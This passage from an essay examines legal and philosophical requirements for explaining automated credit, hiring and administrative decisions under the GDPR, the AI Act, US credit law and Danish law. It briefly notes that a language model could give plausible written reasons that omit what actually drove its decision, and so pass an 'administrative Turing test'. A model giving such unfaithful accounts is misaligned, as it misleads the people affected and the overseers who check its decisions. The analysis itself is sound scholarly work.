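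Comparing letters works less well for borderline cases. Suppose 100 applicants are so close to the cutoff that an officer could defend either lending or refusing. The model recommends refusing the 50 who live on one side of the river and approving the 50 on the other, and the officer agrees each time because each recommendation is reasonable. He can cite high debts in one letter and a recent job change in another. Any two applicants differ in some way, so he can usually justify treating them differently.

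The bank could make this harder by publishing its criteria and their weights in advance. A regulator could also change only the postcode in each application and rerun the model, which would reveal the pattern regardless of the reasons given in the letters. But that test shows what caused the system's decisions, and a justification was supposed to make knowing the cause unnecessary.

### The decision or the decider

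Babic and colleagues see their proposal as a way to carry out an idea from Robbins's *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019). Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. Similarly, a loan refusal needs an explanation, but software that recommends a biopsy from a photograph of a mole doesn't need to provide one if it is more accurate than dermatologists.

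Robbins wants to know which considerations actually contributed to a decision, not just any good reason for it, so that a person can accept or overrule the result. He imagines a chess player who makes the best possible move because it leaves the board looking balanced. The move is justified, but nobody should take the player's advice on the next one. Similarly, an algorithm might correctly label someone a dangerous criminal because of his race, but Robbins says that this explanation fails to justify the label.

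His own solution is to keep machine learning out of decisions that need explaining. He says a person can judge an explanation only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable, and in that case programmers could write those considerations into ordinary software. Babic and colleagues reply that people may know which factors should count without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to consider only grades and test scores and still need machine learning to find the best way to combine them.

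That reply is right, but it doesn't require an opaque system. The second bank used software to find its weights and can still show every applicant the formula. The bank has to justify those weights, but applicants can check that its reasons are about the formula it actually uses.

For systems that remain opaque, Taylor would focus on outcomes rather than reasons. If the fifth bank refused too many people on one side of the river, a regulator could object without first establishing why. Taylor admits it is unclear how well this would protect fairness and individual autonomy. This approach would do little for our applicant, because she could not learn from statistics about thousands of loans that the bank had mistaken her for someone else.

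## What explanations does the law require, and can systems supply them?

A letter explaining a decision may satisfy one legal duty and fail another. European data protection law requires a lender that automates its decisions to describe how it used an applicant's data. American credit law requires the lender to state its main reasons for refusing an applicant. A public authority usually has to state the facts and legal rules that support its decision.

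### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. When the company relies on the contract or her consent, it must at least let her ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

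The company also owes her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in a recital, which is part of the non-binding introductory text that courts use to interpret a law. So lawyers argued for years about whether people had a right to such an explanation.

They also argued about companies that calculate a score and leave the decision to somebody else. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating the score can itself be the automated decision. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, this applies when another company "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make a contract. So the rule may cover our applicant even if a loan officer signs her refusal,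 provided the officer mostly follows the score.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading case on what the information must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment to her. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, claiming that anything more than it had already told her was a trade secret.

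The company had told CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient, because CK could not tell from it how the company had arrived at her score. The explanation also seemed false, because the score showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford €10 a month.

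The company provided nothing more, but the city council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that it had done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said that the company had to disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

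The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, to check the company's account. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. It cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse, nor can it just send her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, since neither would be concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

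### Which explanations would pass?

That suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, such as the third bank's statement that it would have approved our applicant if her debts had been $5,000. The bank would probably have to add a list of the data it used, because a statement about debt alone would not show that a model also used postcodes.

Other methods fit the ruling less well. LIME's formula belongs to a second model, so a bank could hardly present it as the procedure it "actually applied", though it might use the formula to describe how its own model treats applicants like her. Shapley shares depend on the model's real outputs, but they don't show what would have happened if her data had been different. The fifth bank's letter about default rates gives a respectable reason for refusing her, but it would fail because the bank's model follows no such rule. A language model's written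 reasoning would be risky for the same reason, unless the bank had tested whether the reasoning left out something important.

The second bank is in the best position. The judges objected to *complex* formulas, and a sentence or two could explain a formula that subtracts twice her debt from her income.

The CJEU's ruling requires explanations to be both faithful and short. Suzuki and Wang's theorem doesn't show that this is impossible, because the ruling doesn't require a company to explain everything its system would do.

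The CJEU also pointed out that a separate part of the GDPR lets people see the data a company holds about them so they can check it. Our applicant could use this right to discover the three late payments that the fifth bank had mistaken for hers.

### Trade secrets and checking

The CJEU held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

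This seems a sensible compromise, especially when an explanation contradicts the decision, as the one given to CK apparently did. A court that has the formula and the data can check the company's explanation, while the applicant may have to rely on the court. The ruling doesn't guarantee her the list of other scores that the expert wanted.

The CJEU only interprets EU law, so it left the dispute to the court in Vienna. More than five years after CK won her first case, judges were still working out what the company had to tell her. Few people would go to that much trouble over a phone contract, or even a loan.

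### When a person makes the decision

The GDPR's right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on a system's output, if the system is one of the high-risk kinds listed in Annex III, such as those for judging job applicants. As Górski sets out, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation that used the system for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

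Suppose a recruiter read both the neural network's score and the application from Nora, the job applicant in Kasirzadeh's example, and rejected her partly because the score was low. The employer could describe the score's role without any technical method, by saying when the recruiter saw it and how much it usually counts. Telling Nora only that the employer used AI would not be enough.

The main elements of the decision are harder to explain. The recruiter can state his own reasons, though he may be mistaken about them. If he says only that Nora's score was low, she can't respond without knowing what lowered it. Article 86 doesn't specify how much of the model's workings an explanation must cover. A tested counterfactual would give her something to respond to. A justification not based on what the recruiter or the network did would not describe the decision he took.

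Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski argues that this excludes credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive has its own rule. Under the directive, a lender that assesses someone by automated processing must explain the assessment clearly, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The directive requires member states to apply their new rules from 20 November 2026.

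The directive also restricts what lenders may consider. They must use relevant and accurate information about a borrower's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The fifth bank might struggle to defend its use of postcodes under this rule, but our applicant could object only if she knew the bank had used them.

### Did the Omnibus postpone the right?

In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, while the general starting date remains 2 August 2026. Article 86, which sets out the right to an explanation, is in the ninth chapter, as Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* shows, so going by the wording, people have been able to use that right since August.

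The notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* states more loosely that the Omnibus postponed "the rules on high-risk AI systems". An employer could defend that reading by arguing that no hiring system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, because the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. Nora could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

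It is also unclear whether Article 86 covers older systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the postponed requirements will apply to systems already on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the exemption for older systems also limits Article 86, an employer could keep using an unchanged system for years without owing rejected applicants this explanation. A court would have to settle both points.

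### The main reasons for refusing credit

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning was common. Selbst and Barocas trace this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B. A lender that refuses an application must state its specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

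According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must be the factors it actually used, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If a scoring system marked her down for the age of her car, the lender must say that, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The fifth bank's letter about debts would break the rule if late payments or the postcode were among the main reasons and the letter left them out.

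Feature attribution is the natural way to find the principal reasons, and the commentary describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and the other uses the average among all applicants. Both are easy to apply to the second bank's formula, in which income adds points and debt subtracts twice as many. The averages here are invented.

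| | Points for income | Points for debt | Biggest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Our applicant** | 40 | −40 | |
| **People who only just passed** | 50 | −38 | Income, by 10 |
| **All applicants** | 45 | −20 | Debt, by 20 |

The bank can thus choose whether income or debt comes first, just as it could change the Shapley shares by choosing a different reference applicant. With two factors, it can report both. But the commentary states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, so in a model with thirty factors the bank's choice could determine which ones she hears about.

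In 2022, the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said in a circular that the duty also applies to lenders that use complex algorithms. A lender could not defend a vague notice by saying that its model was too opaque to understand. The bureau also warned that post hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders who use them must be able to check that the approximation is accurate. The circular interprets the Act and Regulation B, which still require specific reasons whatever the circular's current status.

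A counterfactual explanation would help the applicant more in practice than a list of reasons, but the American rule doesn't require one. A counterfactual alone would not always satisfy the rule either, because the smallest change that reverses a refusal might involve a factor that contributed little to the decision.

### Holding a machine to an official's standard

Public authorities have a different tradition of giving reasons. One proposal by legal scholars, which starts from Danish administrative law, would hold automated decisions to the standard that already applies to officials rather than a new one written for machines. It distinguishes a legal explanation, which connects the facts of a case to the law, from a causal explanation of what happened inside the person or machine that made the decision.

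Their example is a Danish parent who asks for compensation for lost earnings while caring for a sick child. One legal ground for compensation is that the illness is serious, chronic or long-term. If the authority refuses because the illness is not serious enough, it should identify the illness, state what counts as serious under the law, and explain why this illness falls short. The parent can then appeal with a doctor's report. The scholars doubt that a list of the algorithm's weights would help.

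Danish law requires the explanation to be truthful, to cover the whole decision and to refer to the particular case. German law similarly requires the essential factual and legal reasons. France and Britain rely more on duties to explain particular kinds of decision. A feature attribution showing that the diagnosis lowered the parent's score by 0.3 would not meet the Danish or German requirements, because it doesn't connect the diagnosis to the legal test. A counterfactual would help only if it concerned something the law treats as relevant, such as how long the illness had lasted.

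If the medical evidence is clear, a court can correct a wrong refusal whatever caused it. In a borderline case, the standard has the same weakness as other justifications, because the stated reason may not be the real one. A model might recommend refusing the parent because families in that district rarely qualify, and the caseworker could still write a proper letter about the illness. The requirement of truthfulness should rule this out, but a court that looks only at the legal argument would not notice.

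To apply the standard, the scholars propose an "administrative Turing test". An authority would compare decisions made by officials alone with those made by the algorithm, and could use the algorithm only if a person could not immediately tell them apart. The authority would repeat the test to maintain quality.

This would catch clumsy or irrelevant explanations, but a language model could pass by giving plausible reasons that leave out what influenced its decision. The authority would also need to change irrelevant facts in the files, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, and see whether the decisions changed.

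### When the prediction is one of the facts

A legal explanation can also be formally complete but give the person very little information. Suppose a rule denies bail to defendants who are likely to commit another crime. A judge cites the rule, reports that an algorithm rates the defendant as high-risk, and refuses bail. The judge has connected a fact to the law, but the fact is a prediction that no one in court can explain.

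Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* that inscrutable predictions conflict with the duty to give reasons. They call an algorithm inscrutable if people can't independently verify its predictions when they receive them. Some black boxes are not inscrutable by this definition. For example, an official can check a face recognition match by comparing the two photographs, and some models can show the data and calculations behind a prediction that a factory is probably polluting.

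Their first argument concerns individual decisions. Giving someone adequate reasons is part of respecting her as an agent, so something of moral value is lost each time an authority relies on an inscrutable prediction. They don't want to ban these algorithms, and they accept that the loss may be small or that greater efficiency may outweigh it.

The other argument concerns what happens if authorities use such algorithms widely. The sociologist Max Weber described modern history as "disenchantment", in which people come to see the world as something they can understand. Government by officials who act on expertise and reason was part of that change. Sarid and Ben-Zvi fear a partial reversal, in which public life increasingly depends on predictions that may be accurate but that nobody can explain.

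Sarid and Ben-Zvi present this forecast as a long-term possibility. Their claim is about how people experience the state, so it could be true even if people never understood officials as well as they thought, as experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues suggest.

The argument about individual decisions seems stronger to me, although it applies to some human predictions too. A probation officer's hunch that a defendant will reoffend is no easier to verify than an algorithm's score. But the defendant's lawyer can question the officer about the hunch, and there is nobody to question when the judge has only a score.

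A post hoc explanation would not fully solve this problem, because the court would have to trust the explanation as well as the prediction. A readable model would do better. A court using the Broward County rule list could tell a defendant that the list rated him high-risk because he is 19 and male. He could check this against the list, and his lawyer could argue that a court should not hold his age and sex against him.
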